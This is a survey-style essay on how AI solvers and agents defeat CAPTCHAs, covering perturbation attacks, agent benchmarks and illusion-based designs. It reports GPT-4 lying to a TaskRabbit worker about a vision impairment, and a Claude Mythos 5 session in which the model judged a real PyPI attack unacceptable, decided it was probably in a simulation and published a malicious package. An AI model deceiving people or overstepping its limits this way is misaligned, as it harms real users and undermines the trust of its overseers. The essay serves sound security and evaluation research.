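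Oddly, worse labels made the solver more resistant to new perturbations. The language model mislabelled about 30 per cent of the training pictures. The site could not reproduce those errors, so its copy learned something different from the real detector, and perturbations computed on the copy transferred less well. Gradient agreement between the two models measured 0.42 when the site could reproduce the solver's training exactly and 0.02 when the solver learned from the language model's labels. An attacker therefore does not need an expensive model to label the pictures, although poorer labels reduce accuracy on clean pictures.

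Salman and Bicakci conclude that the site never durably defeats the solver, which is true in the simulation, but the perturbations still had a lasting effect. Even after retraining, the detector's accuracy on newly perturbed pictures averaged 60 to 64 per cent, about 20 percentage points below its original accuracy on clean ones. A site might consider that a partial success if the detector were the only solver it faced.

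The simulation used a fixed collection of labelled pictures from the reCAPTCHA family rather than live puzzles, and it covered only grids of separate photographs. The researchers did not use the language model to label single photographs cut into 16 squares, because it is less precise on those than a good small detector. The largest limitation is that every perturbation was aimed at the detector.

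### A perturbation aimed at both models

The paper assumes that the site does not know whether the solver includes a vision-language model. Now that the method is public, a site would have reason to suspect that it does. It could then look for one perturbation that misleads both models, by maximising

L₁(x + δ) + λ · L₂(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where L₁ is the detector's loss, L₂ is the language model's and λ sets the balance between them. Salman and Bicakci do not test such a perturbation.

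The linear classifier described earlier roughly illustrates why defeating two solvers is harder than defeating one. A perturbation budget of 4/255 was enough to move its total by 23.6. If the site faces two such classifiers whose weights have unrelated signs, a perturbation chosen for one has almost no effect on the other, because the helpful and harmful changes mostly cancel.

But the signs agree on about half of the inputs, where a single change can work against both classifiers. If the site splits the remaining inputs evenly between the two, their effects cancel and each total moves by about 11.8. This is half the original shift, but it still raises a total of −10 to 1.8 and the probability to 86 per cent. Real networks are not linear and may not share weaknesses to this extent, so the example shows only that misleading two models need not require very large changes to the inputs.

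M-Attack also provides some evidence from real models. It misled commercial models by transfer alone, though much less often at a budget of 4/255 than at 8/255. Salman and Bicakci's language model should be an easier target because its weights are public. A site that guessed which model the solver used could compute gradients on it directly.

Such a perturbation could also corrupt the training labels. In the retraining experiment, the language model's ordinary errors reduced performance by only about 6 percentage points. But if the perturbation made the model label every bus a boat, the detector would learn that mistake. Retraining would make the solver worse, much as Nightshade is meant to damage a generator that learns from altered pictures.

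The attacker could respond by comparing the labels with those from a second language model, which might differ, or by treating a rejected answer as a sign that some labels could be wrong. The site would also have to check that people could still recognise the pictures. Until someone runs the experiment, the claim that retraining restores the solver applies only to perturbations that leave its labeller mostly unaffected.

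### Changing the puzzle every day

A site can replace its CAPTCHA perturbations every day, which an artist cannot do for a picture already posted, and solving a puzzle is useless once it has expired.

The benefit of a daily change depends partly on how many puzzles the solver attempts. At 17 seconds each, the 200 puzzles that produced most of the detector's recovery would take about 57 minutes, plus retraining time. A large operation running many browsers could collect them in minutes. A small one might not collect enough before the next change, though it could rely on the language model in the meantime.

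The solver also gets clearer feedback, because the site immediately accepts or rejects each answer, while the site cannot be certain which visitors are programs. A rise in the number of visitors who pass could mean that the perturbation has stopped working or that more people have visited. The simulation avoids this problem by letting the site copy nearly everything about the solver, but a real site would probably have less information.

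### Sixteen designs in the 2026 survey

Zhang and colleagues grade 16 CAPTCHA designs on the same criteria they apply to protected pictures.

| Criterion | Grades |
|---|---|
| Access to the solver | White-box: 7; grey-box: 6; black-box: 3 |
| Countermeasures tested | None: 5; routine processing: 6; methods aimed at the protection: 5 |
| Test setting | Laboratory: 8; external: 8; sustained operation: 0 |

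The even split between laboratory and external evidence overstates the strength of the external evidence, because a single study with human participants counts as external. DeepCAPTCHA is in the external group. Shi and colleagues' 2019 system is in the laboratory group, although they report a usability evaluation. Zhang and colleagues also put Du and colleagues' design in the laboratory group. They rate its access as grey-box, although Du and colleagues claim success against black-box models.

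The survey lists none of its 16 designs as being in sustained operation, but this may be partly due to which designs it covers. It omits the system in *Text Captcha Is Dead?*, whose subtitle describes "a large scale deployment".

The choice of solvers used to test the surveyed designs is more worrying for this approach. Fourteen of the 16 designs were tested against conventional image-recognition networks, one of them alongside text-recognition software. Only two were tested against vision-language models, and those two rely on illusions or spatial reasoning instead of computed perturbations. So none of the survey's perturbation-based designs has been tested against the kind of model that kept 75 per cent of its answers right in Salman and Bicakci's experiment.

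## General-purpose AI agents facing CAPTCHAs

A general-purpose agent usually encounters a CAPTCHA during another task, such as opening an account for its user. It has no solver built for that specific puzzle.

In 2023, GPT-4 got past a CAPTCHA by asking a person to solve it. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, was testing the model for dangerous abilities before OpenAI released it. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and it replied that it had a vision impairment. Spammers had long used a similar method, paying people to solve CAPTCHAs for them.

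In July 2025, a user posted screenshots of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's browser-operating product, ticking a Cloudflare verification box by itself and passing the check. The agent commented that the step was necessary to prove it was not a bot. The episode is weak evidence of puzzle-solving ability, because this kind of check uses hidden signals to determine whether a visitor passes.

Researchers began measuring agents' ability to solve CAPTCHAs in the same year. Luo, Li and colleagues built Open CaptchaWorld, a set of 20 types of puzzle on which people scored 93.3 per cent and the best agent 40.0 per cent. Teoh, Lin and colleagues built Halligan, which uses a vision-language model to plan solutions to unfamiliar types of puzzle. It solved 60.7 per cent of puzzles across 26 families. This score can't be compared directly with the 40.0 per cent, because the puzzles differed and Halligan, unlike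 the agents tested on Open CaptchaWorld, was designed for CAPTCHAs.

Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* reports tests of three large models on Google's reCAPTCHA version 2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60 per cent of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56 per cent and GPT-5 in 28 per cent. All three did best on a fixed grid of separate photographs and worst on a single photograph cut into squares. Roundtable sells a rival way of detecting bots, so it has an interest in showing that puzzles fail. Even so, the large models did worse than the small image-recognition program that Plesner and colleagues trained for the task, which eventually got through in every run.

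### How HLL tests an agent

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten families of puzzle using Humanity's Last Line of Verification, the most detailed benchmark so far. Each agent interacted with a simulated web page until it submitted an answer, used up its allowed actions or attempts, or reached a 20-minute limit.

The researchers varied the conditions around the puzzles:

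1. **Clean page.** The puzzle appears by itself at normal difficulty, and only the final answer counts. All ten families have this version.
2. **Distractions.** The same puzzle sits inside a realistic web page. At the stronger level, the page also has decoy buttons outside the puzzle. All ten families have this version too.
3. **Hard variants.** The puzzle itself gets harder. A slider must stop closer to the right position, for example, or a scrambled picture has two pairs of swapped tiles instead of one. Five families have a hard variant.
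4. **Trace validation.** The answer must be correct, and the record of clicks and drags must also look like a genuine solution. Eight families have this version.

The next table describes the families and gives the score of Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model on clean pages. The last column gives the best score any of the eight models reached with trace validation. Scores are percentages rounded to whole numbers.

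| Puzzle | What the agent must do | Claude Opus 4.6, clean page | Best model, trace validated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Read a short distorted code and type it | 100 | Not tested |
| Slider | Drag a control until a gap in the picture closes | 98 | 48 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Missing patch | Pick the piece that completes a picture | 98 | 50 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Category | Pick every picture of a named kind | 98 | 52 (GPT-5.4) |
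| Jigsaw | Drag a missing piece into place | 98 | 30 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Image sequence | Click objects in a cluttered picture in order | 97 | 51 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Tile restoration | Swap misplaced tiles | 97 | 50 (GPT-5.4) |
| Logic and arithmetic | Work out a result and enter it | 96 | Not tested |
| Board | Move pieces until five stand in a row | 63 | 90 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Icon sequence | Click symbols in a given order | 56 | 20 (Claude Opus 4.6) |

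Four of the eight models read every text code correctly. Clicking icons in order was the hardest task, with an average success rate of 21 per cent across all eight. The agent has to find several symbols, click each one accurately and keep track of which it has clicked, so a single mistake fails the attempt.

### Cluttered pages and harder puzzles

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90.0 per cent on clean pages, 79.2 per cent with distractions and 62.0 per cent on the hard variants. The last figure covers only five puzzle families. The model averaged 97.8 per cent on clean versions of those five, so the harder puzzles lowered its score by about 36 points, rather than the 28 implied by its overall clean average.

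The table compares each condition with clean pages for the same families. It leaves out GLM-5V, MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen-Max, which averaged 9 to 20 per cent even on clean pages.

| Model | Clean, all ten | Distractions, all ten | Clean, five | Hard, same five | Clean, eight | Trace validated, same eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 97.8 | 62.0 | 88.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 65.8 | 73.7 | 24.0 | 71.3 | 45.0 |
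| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 79.2 | 37.0 | 65.8 | 26.3 |
| Grok-4 | 58.2 | 48.8 | 47.0 | 9.0 | 51.0 | 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4 | 26.0 | 32.6 | 6.0 | 29.6 | 5.0 |

Distractions barely changed GPT-5.4's average score, but its slider score rose from 68.5 to 100 per cent and its board puzzle score fell from 61.5 to 26 per cent. Clutter has no obvious way of making a slider easier, so some of these changes are probably due to chance. In the failures that Song and colleagues examined, agents acted on parts of the page outside the puzzle or clicked where the target would have been on a clean page.

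Making the puzzle harder had a larger and more consistent effect, but Song and colleagues report no scores for people. People might also struggle with a narrow slider tolerance or blurred candidate pieces, as they did with the crowded letters that almost stopped Bursztein and colleagues' solver. The machine's fall from 97.8 to 62.0 per cent therefore does not show that the harder puzzles are better at telling machines from people.

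### Correct answers that fail the trace check

With trace validation, an attempt succeeds only if

A × V = 1,

where A is 1 for a correct answer and V is 1 for an acceptable trace. The rules for V depend on the puzzle. For sliders and jigsaws, the record must show a continuous drag. For ordered clicks, the pattern of clicks must not be implausibly regular. In selection puzzles, the software looks for an agent that keeps repeating the same mistake, and on boards it checks that every move was legal.

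Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0 per cent to 23.8 per cent on the eight families with this check, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 71.3 to 45.0 per cent and took the lead. If the models found the right answer as often as before, about 27 per cent of Opus 4.6's correct answers (23.8 / 88.0) and 63 per cent of Gemini's had an acceptable trace. That assumption may not hold exactly, but the reversal suggests that solving a puzzle and leaving a convincing record of solving it are separate abilities.

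An agent may fail a CAPTCHA even when its model understands the puzzle, because of the software that carries out its commands in the browser. If this software moves a slider in one jump, the trace fails even though the slider ends in the right place. Changing the software might then raise the score without making the model better at puzzles. Song and colleagues give examples of traces with jumps and missing steps, but do not separate the model's contribution from the software's.

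The missing human baseline matters even more here. A check that rejects most agents is valuable only if nearly all people pass it, including those with tremors, unusual pointing devices or a habit of retrying the same wrong answer. The benchmark also leaves out hidden signals such as the browser's history, which largely determined whether agents passed reCAPTCHA version 3. An agent that fails HLL's trace check might therefore pass a live service's check from a trusted browser, and an agent with a perfect trace might still fail the live check.

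### An oddity in the published figures

HLL's individual scores deserve some caution because they follow a pattern that the paper does not explain. Song and colleagues report each family's score in steps of a quarter of a point. The results for clean and distracted pages form 16 rows of ten scores, with one row for each model in each condition. The scores in every row add up to an even whole number, which would almost never happen if they varied freely in quarter-point steps.

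Totals like these would make sense if each family had 50 puzzles, since every score would then be a multiple of two. The totals for the hard variants fit 20 puzzles per family, and those with trace validation fit ten. But the separate scores do not fit these numbers, and the paper does not give the number of puzzles used for each.

The averages are more reliable than the scores for single families. If the trace-validated averages come from ten puzzles in each of eight families, Opus 4.6 passed 19 of 80 puzzles and GPT-5.4 passed 21, which is too close to rank them. Gemini's 36 would be a clear lead over both, and Opus 4.6's fall from 88.0 to 23.8 per cent would be far too large to explain by chance.

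### A poor assistant can still defeat a barrier

Song and colleagues conclude that agents are not yet reliable substitutes for people on protected websites. This is reasonable as a conclusion about usefulness, because an agent that gets past the CAPTCHA a quarter of the time can't be relied on to book an appointment.

For the website, by contrast, even a 1 per cent success rate is too high by Bursztein and colleagues' standard. In HLL, at least one model passed each family with trace validation at least 20 per cent of the time, and at least one passed each hard variant at least 40 per cent of the time. Using the best model for each family would have given an average pass rate of 49 per cent with trace validation, though choosing those models after seeing the results slightly inflates this figure.

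Cost limits how much this helps a spammer. Suppose that one attempt by an agent costs 1 cent in computing. At a success rate of 23.8 per cent, each pass costs

1 / 0.238 ≈ 4.2 cents,

while the solving services that Ousat and colleagues tested charged half a cent or less per puzzle. A spammer who needs a million passes would do better to buy them. For an agent that meets one CAPTCHA in the course of a longer task, however, a few cents hardly matter. Large models may therefore change the situation less for mass abuse, which CAPTCHAs were invented to prevent, than for single tasks that a program could not previously finish.

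An attacker could also exceed these scores by training on the target site's puzzles. Song and colleagues do not describe any such training, but the detector in Salman and Bicakci's self-improving solver learned from the puzzles it encountered.

### Seeing a target and pointing to it

Agents in HLL often identified the right target but then clicked or dragged in the wrong place. *Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM* (Fehrensen and Hubler, 2026) isolates this problem in a smaller experiment, which tested models on ten examples each of three types of puzzle from live darknet sites. The visitor has to click the only ring with a gap in the first type, turn the centre of a picture until it matches its surroundings in the second, and pick the squares of a nine-square grid that contain insects in the third.

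| Model | Open ring | Rotation, angle given | Rotation, chosen from eight pictures | Insects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| Grok 4.20, no reasoning | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 10% | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 70% | 80% | 100% |

On the ring puzzles, the models also had to explain their answers. In one case, Grok correctly described the only open ring as cyan and in the lower center of the picture, but gave coordinates too far from it to pass. A click could miss by up to 30 pixels and still pass. GPT-4o missed by 105 pixels on average and Grok by 97, compared with 2 for Gemini.

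Grok made a similar mistake with the insects. It recognised them but failed to turn what it saw into the required answer. Without reasoning, it described an insect as in the middle row on the left, which is square 4, and then answered 5. It sometimes answered 10, though the grid has only nine squares. Its score rose from 10 to 90 per cent when the researchers switched on its reasoning mode, in which the model works through the problem before answering.

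The rotation puzzle shows another gap between recognition and action, because GPT-4o and Grok could often recognise the correct position but could not work out how far to turn the picture to reach it. They did no better than guessing when they had to state the angle. When Fehrensen and Hubler instead showed them the picture in all eight possible positions and asked which looked right, GPT-4o's score rose from 10 to 50 per cent and Grok's to between 60 and 70 per cent.

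These weaknesses may not protect a website for long. Gemini pointed to the rings easily, and Opus 4.6 scored 98 per cent on HLL's sliders. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the researchers used it because they could not fix the randomness setting on newer OpenAI models. The percentages are also rough because there were only ten puzzles of each type.

### When a model overrules a correct tool

A model that cannot point accurately can use other software for that part of the task. Fehrensen and Hubler gave each model access to conventional image-processing programs, including the script that had solved all ten rotation puzzles. Every model then scored 100 per cent on the rings. Gemini had already done so without help, but the program cut its average time from 88 seconds to 18.

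On the rotation puzzles, GPT-4o and Grok submitted the script's answers and scored 100 per cent. Gemini, which had done best without help, rejected two correct answers and scored 80 per cent. In one puzzle, the best fit was a turn of about 129 degrees, but the site accepted only multiples of 45, so the script proposed 135. This left the picture slightly out of line, so Gemini rejected it and chose 315 degrees, which was 180 degrees from the correct answer.

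When the researchers let the script propose the exact angle instead, Gemini accepted all ten answers. This suggests that its earlier failures came from detecting a real misalignment without allowing for the site's rounding, while Help Net Security blames a broader readiness to overrule a tool that was right. Because Gemini could detect the misalignment, it did worse on this puzzle than models that could not judge the answer at all.

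The experiment shows that it is risky for a designer to rely on tasks that current models do badly. A puzzle that requires exact geometry may defeat a language model, but conventional programs handle exact geometry well. Gemini alone took 67 seconds on each rotation puzzle, while the script solved each one almost instantly. To resist an agent that can call such programs, a puzzle has to be hard for the model and the programs working together.

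### Claude Mythos 5 at the PyPI registration page

A case from outside the benchmarks gives a less flattering picture of a strong model. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 had to hack a fictional company. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The model decided to plant a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software, and it needed an account to do so.

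Anthropic's assessment contains little about CAPTCHAs. It reports that the model spent most of the session trying to upload the package, which included long searches for a usable email account and phone number. Journalists found the CAPTCHAs in the 1,022-page transcript of the session, which Anthropic also released.

Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes a press account of an AI model trying to pick the shape that did not match the others in a puzzle. The model kept going over the same pictures, doubted its conclusions and took so long that the puzzle expired. At one point, it also failed to notice that a CAPTCHA had opened in a new window. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals rogue AI agents hate CAPTCHAs, just like you*, the model also failed to read a five-letter code, then had trouble with sets of crocodile and frog pictures.

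Accounts disagree about how much of the transcript this took up. Inc. Russia puts it at about 150 pages. Infobae's *Anthropic revela el punto débil de sus agentes de IA rebeldes* (2026) puts it at hundreds of pages and quotes a data scientist who estimated about 95 per cent. That percentage seems exaggerated, because Anthropic's timeline shows that the model also harvested credentials and worked on a second package.

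The model eventually passed the CAPTCHA, registered an account and published its package, which 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that were checking new packages for malware. The CAPTCHA caused a long delay but did not prevent the harm. A delay of hours per account would make spamming impractical, because spammers need many accounts, but this attack needed only one.

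### Why one transcript and a benchmark can disagree

Mythos 5 struggled with animal pictures, although Opus 4.6, an older Claude model, solved 98 per cent of HLL's category puzzles. Speed may be one reason. Inc. Russia reports that some of Mythos 5's answers may have been right, but that the token proving it had passed expired before it submitted the form. The model succeeded after it went through the steps faster. HLL gave agents 20 minutes per puzzle, so such slowness would rarely have counted against them.

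A fault like this also makes a single session misleading. If a model solves 55 per cent of puzzles and its attempts are independent, it would fail ten times in a row only about once in 3,000 sessions. If every answer arrives too late, it fails every time, however well it recognises the pictures. A long run of failures is therefore better evidence of one persistent obstacle than of poor vision, though Mythos 5 also seems, from the reports, to have had trouble with the pictures.

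The setting differed in other ways. TechRadar quotes a passage of the model's output about the format of the data it was sending, which suggests that for part of the session it was composing web requests itself rather than clicking on a page. The puzzles also came from hCaptcha, which most of the solving services in Ousat and colleagues' tests did not handle. The benchmarks give stronger evidence of how often agents pass, because they repeat the same tasks under known conditions. The transcript is more useful for learning what can go wrong on a real site, where an agent also has to deal with expiry times, new windows and requests for a phone number.

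### A CAPTCHA as evidence that a site is real

The incident also shows that a CAPTCHA can give an agent evidence that its environment is real. Early in the session, Mythos 5 wrote that the bot protection on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it acknowledged that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an unacceptable attack on real users. It then concluded that it was probably in a simulation and carried on.

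Anthropic's researchers later restarted a copy of the model from this point and asked why it was going ahead if the target might be real. It answered that registering an account was not the harmful step, and that it would stop if it met identity checks that looked genuine. This exchange was not part of the original session, in which the model met several CAPTCHAs and requests for a phone number and treated them as obstacles in the exercise.

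An agent that meets a CAPTCHA has reason to conclude that its operator has not arranged access to the site, and perhaps that it should ask before continuing, whereas a person learns only that the site wants to keep out bots. Benchmarks such as HLL measure only whether the agent gets through, so an agent that stops to ask gets no credit for it.

### Newer models

HLL's results are already dated because developers have since introduced stronger models, including Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Schneier mentions unofficial reports that Astra completed all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game by Neal Agarwal that parodies CAPTCHAs. He compares these reports with the Mythos 5 transcript and finds it hard to know what to believe.

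Both could be true. Many people have played and discussed the game's fixed puzzles, so a model may have learned some of the solutions from the web, and reports of a success omit the number of earlier attempts. The game is also a poor test of humanity. One of Schneier's readers, who had worked in biology for years, could not get past the fourth level because he disagreed with its definition of a vegetable.

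## CAPTCHAs built on illusions, hidden figures and motion

A perturbation computed against one model may barely affect another, so a site that perturbs its puzzles has to guess which model an attacker will use. Some designers avoid this by building puzzles from things that people perceive but current models in general do not, such as a word hidden in a landscape or a shape that appears only when it moves. These designs need no gradients from any particular model.

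### A hidden picture in a scene

Ding, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *IllusionCAPTCHA*, hide one picture inside another. A visitor might see a forest whose light and dark areas also form the Eiffel Tower. The software makes each puzzle in four steps:

1. It takes a base picture to hide, which shows either a short word such as "sun" or a famous object or character.
2. It gives this picture to a diffusion model together with a description of a scene, such as "huge forest". The model draws the forest but follows the layout of the base picture.
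3. It draws 50 versions and keeps the one whose cosine similarity to the base picture is lowest, on the assumption that programs will find it hardest to recognise.
4. It adds a question and four possible answers.

The third step does not check whether people can still see the hidden picture. The researchers instead rely on a fixed blending strength that they found suitable for people.

One of the four answers names the hidden picture. The other three describe the scene, and at least one is long and detailed because language models tend to describe pictures that way. The question asks for the "true and detailed" answer, which is meant to steer people to the hidden picture and models to the long description. Choosing the long description is therefore some evidence that the visitor is a program.

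GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the predicted wrong answer on all 30 test puzzles on both attempts. They also failed to name any of the hidden pictures when asked directly. The marking was strict. A model had to name the particular bridge, for example, rather than just answer "bridge". In some of its failures, GPT-4o made out the shape of a hidden character but could not say who it was.

Ten people named 83 per cent of the hidden words and 88 per cent of the hidden objects. In a separate test with 23 people, 20 passed the full CAPTCHA on the first attempt, two on the second, and one needed more than three. People failed mainly because they recognised a television character but did not know its name. Ding and colleagues compare this with existing image CAPTCHAs, which only 30 per cent of their participants passed first time. Searles and colleagues reported 81 per cent accuracy for image grids,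 so the comparison probably exaggerates the improvement.

The models' score of zero also makes the test look more secure than it is. A program that ignored the picture and picked an answer at random would pass a quarter of the time, far above Bursztein and colleagues' 1 per cent limit. It could do even better by looking for the odd one out, because three of the four answers describe the same scene. The experiment shows that the lure works on models that have not been prepared for it.

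### Objects in black and white patches

A Mooney image is a picture reduced to black and white, with no greys, which removes most of the texture and many of the edges. It may look like scattered blots until the viewer suddenly recognises the subject, such as a tiger. The psychologist Craig Mooney coloured the originals by hand in 1957, according to *MooneyMaker* (2026), which describes software for making such images.

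Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *MI-CAPTCHA*, generate such pictures from ordinary photographs. A neural network first reduces the photograph to two colours, while keeping the features that a standard image-recognition network extracts close to those of the original. The software then divides the picture into patches and adjusts the difficulty with two settings. One, α, is the share of the object's patches that it keeps. The other, β, sets the clutter around the object:

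density of patches in the background = β × density of patches in the object.

At β = 1, the background is as densely patched as the tiger, so density no longer reveals the tiger. Finally, the software may swap black and white.

In the main version, the visitor sees four Mooney images and has to pick every one that shows a tiger. In another version, the visitor sees one image with four red dots and picks the dots that lie on the object. Li and colleagues had 120 people and a YOLO object detector solve 100 puzzles at each of four settings. The last column of the table gives the calculated chance that a random guess is right if the program knows how many pictures to pick.

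| Pictures that show the target | People | YOLO | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 31.3% | 25% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 10.5% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 63.1% | 4.1% | 25% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 0% | 100% |

Li and colleagues recommend using two targets, the number at which people most outperform YOLO. But if a site always used two, guessing would succeed more often than YOLO. Varying the number would give limited protection, because four pictures allow only 15 possible answers, so always guessing the most common one would succeed at least 1 time in 15 on average. The test is also slow, taking people about 50 seconds per puzzle, compared with the 10.4 seconds that Searles and colleagues measured for reCAPTCHA's image challenges.

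The study's main strength is that the researchers trained detectors on Mooney images. They made three from each training photograph in two public collections, the larger of which has 118,287 training photographs, and fine-tuned two detectors, YOLO and DINO, on the results. On the larger collection, YOLO found the main object in 67.3 per cent of ordinary photographs but only 25.8 per cent of Mooney images. On the other, a collection of animal pictures, the figures were 74.8 and 32.4 per cent. DINO did slightly worse.

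People recognised 93.7 per cent of the Mooney images in a separate experiment, but they saw them at the easiest setting, with all the object's patches and no added clutter. The detectors were tested on a random mixture of settings, most of them harder, so the difference between 93.7 per cent and the detectors' score of about 30 per cent overstates people's advantage.

### Figures that appear only in motion

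*Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Motion Vision CAPTCHA, in which the visitor watches a three-second looping video of dots and picks one of six answers. A single frame looks like a random field of dots. When the video plays, the figure's dots move differently from those in the background, and people see the figure at once.

The figure may be a string of four characters, a rotating object such as a car, or a person performing an action, shown only as points of light on the body. Thirty people each tried 60 puzzles, and ten models tried all 600 using software that let them operate a browser. The researchers then removed the background dots and repeated the test.

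| Hidden figure | People | Ten models | Best of the ten, without background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 100% | 13.5–17.0% | 100% |
| Rotating object | 100% | 13.5–17.0% | 75.5% |
| Human action | 98.8% | 14.5–20.5% | 29.5% |

A random guess succeeds 16.7 per cent of the time, so the models extracted almost no useful information from the videos. Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 90.0 per cent on the clean pages of Song and colleagues' benchmark, scored 15.3 per cent here. Seven of the ten models scored exactly 13.5 per cent on the text puzzles, which suggests that they used the same default, such as always choosing the first answer, rather than guessing independently.

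The control without background dots shows that neither the browser nor the answer format caused most of the difficulty. But the models still did badly on human actions when nothing hid the figure, so they also had trouble interpreting the points of light.

An agent that works from occasional screenshots might fail simply because it sees too few frames, so the researchers gave the models ten frames per second directly, without a browser. The models' averages rose only to between 17.0 and 20.9 per cent.

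The paper's headline figure for the best agent, 16.8 per cent, excludes a test in which GPT-5.4 scored 20.8 per cent using its built-in computer controls. Random guessing would score that high on 600 puzzles less than 1 per cent of the time. But the researchers tested 13 combinations of model and control software, so one such result is only weak evidence that GPT-5.4 saw anything.

The study did not test a solver built for the puzzle. In the text puzzles, the characters and the background drift in opposite directions, and software for estimating movement in video has existed for decades. Without the background, seven of the ten models read at least 96 per cent of the text. An attacker might therefore need only a conventional program to separate the dots and an existing model to read what remains, just as a short script solved the rotation puzzle that GPT-4o failed.

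### Speech reduced to a few tones

*Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ding, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents IllusionAudio, an audio CAPTCHA designed by some of the researchers behind IllusionCAPTCHA. It uses sine-wave speech, in which a few pure tones follow the main resonances of a voice. The result sounds like whistling, but people can understand the words.

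The software generates a spoken phrase of at most two seconds, converts it into tones, and discards a random amount of detail so that a program cannot rebuild the original recording. The visitor hears a normal recording and chooses the clip with the same words from a small set of converted clips. Unlike most audio CAPTCHAs, the test requires no typing.

All 63 participants, including people with visual impairments, passed IllusionAudio on the first attempt. The average first-attempt success rate on seven existing audio CAPTCHAs was 61.9 per cent. Three audio-language models never passed IllusionAudio, and neither did two OpenAI speech recognisers that sent their transcripts to GPT-4o. On the existing tests, the audio-language models passed 41.67 per cent of the time and the recognisers 49.99 per cent.

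The results for people are excellent, but the evidence that machines fail is less convincing. Two of the three audio-language models have only about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A score of zero is also worse than guessing, which would sometimes pick the right clip from a small set. A solver only has to match one clip with another, without rebuilding the original recording, and the conversion keeps the rhythm and broad frequency pattern of the speech.

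### Four premises of a lasting gap

The case for relying on such tests over the long term needs four premises:

1. People share the ability that the test requires.
2. Current models lack it.
3. Training on examples will not supply it.
4. A site can generate puzzles in bulk without revealing their answers.

All four designs provide evidence for the second premise, at least for the models their makers tested. Zhao, Parde and Tong (2025), in *Convolutional neural networks lack human-level robustness*, also found that an older type of image-recognition network was less robust than people at recognising two-tone faces. The motion study is the most persuasive because it used recent models and a control. IllusionCAPTCHA was tested on models from 2024, and Li and colleagues tried a general-purpose model, GPT-4V, on Mooney images only as an illustration.

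An untrained model's failure does not establish the third premise, because the model might succeed after training. Salman and Bicakci, for example, taught a detector to recognise taxis with only ten pictures. Of the four designs, only the Mooney CAPTCHA was tested against solvers trained on its own kind of picture. Those solvers did poorly, which supports the premise, but they were two object detectors and not the much larger vision-language models. IllusionAudio's designers excluded attackers who train on sine-wave speech and left them to future work.

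*Spatial CAPTCHA* (Kharlamova, He and colleagues, 2025) even gives a reason to doubt the third premise. It has seven types of generated puzzle that require spatial reasoning. People solved nearly all the puzzles, while leading models did much worse. Yet Kharlamova and colleagues suggest that people's answers to such puzzles, set in real scenes, could be used to train models to reason better about space. If they are right, running the test would help to close the gap between people and models that it depends on.

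The fourth premise also works against the third. In each of these designs, the software starts with the answer and generates a puzzle from it, so it can easily produce thousands of puzzles. But anyone who can copy the software can produce labelled training examples just as easily, without paying people to label them, and von Ahn and colleagues' definition of a CAPTCHA requires the site to publish how the test works.

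Generating a puzzle without revealing its answer is hard, as IllusionCAPTCHA's three similar answers show. Li and colleagues made their Mooney images from public, labelled photographs, which is fine for an experiment. A live site would need private photographs, because a solver could try to match each puzzle to a public source.

### People who cannot see or hear the figure

Every human study here supports the first premise, but the samples are small for a claim about everyone. Suppose that one person in 100 has a condition that prevents them from seeing figures defined by motion. About 74 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰), a group of 30 volunteers would include nobody with the condition, and the test would seem to suit everybody. On a site with a million visitors, it would shut out 10,000 people. Li and colleagues recruited only participants "without visual cognitive impairments", so their study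 could not show how people with those impairments would do.

Mooney images are difficult for many people with normal sight too. *MooneyMaker* notes that viewers often do not recognise them at first, and reports tests of people before and after they saw the original picture as a cue. A CAPTCHA cannot offer that cue without giving away the answer. The amount of smoothing the software applies to a picture also affects how easily people can interpret it. A site that generates puzzles in bulk therefore needs to test samples on people, or some visitors will get a puzzle that hardly anyone can solve.

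Ding and colleagues found that how well people identified the hidden figures varied with their age and country. They propose using fruit, restaurants and landscapes instead of famous characters, which would help the visitors who recognised a face but could not name it.

Blind people cannot solve a visual CAPTCHA, whichever picture it uses. IllusionAudio could be an alternative for those who can hear, but deafblind people could use none of the four designs. A strong motion test would also add little protection if a program could request a weak audio test instead.

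### Replacing a test before solvers catch up

Designers can reply that they never needed the third premise because, as von Ahn and colleagues said in 2003, a site can replace a CAPTCHA once a program solves it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues similarly say that they measure a gap in current agents and do not claim that machines will never see motion. Their conclusion, however, calls motion perception a "robust foundation" for telling people from machines.

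Researchers have suggested many replacements. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) proposes pictures made of keyboard characters and recordings of overlapping voices, and *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) aims for a large and varied supply of puzzles that are hard for agents.

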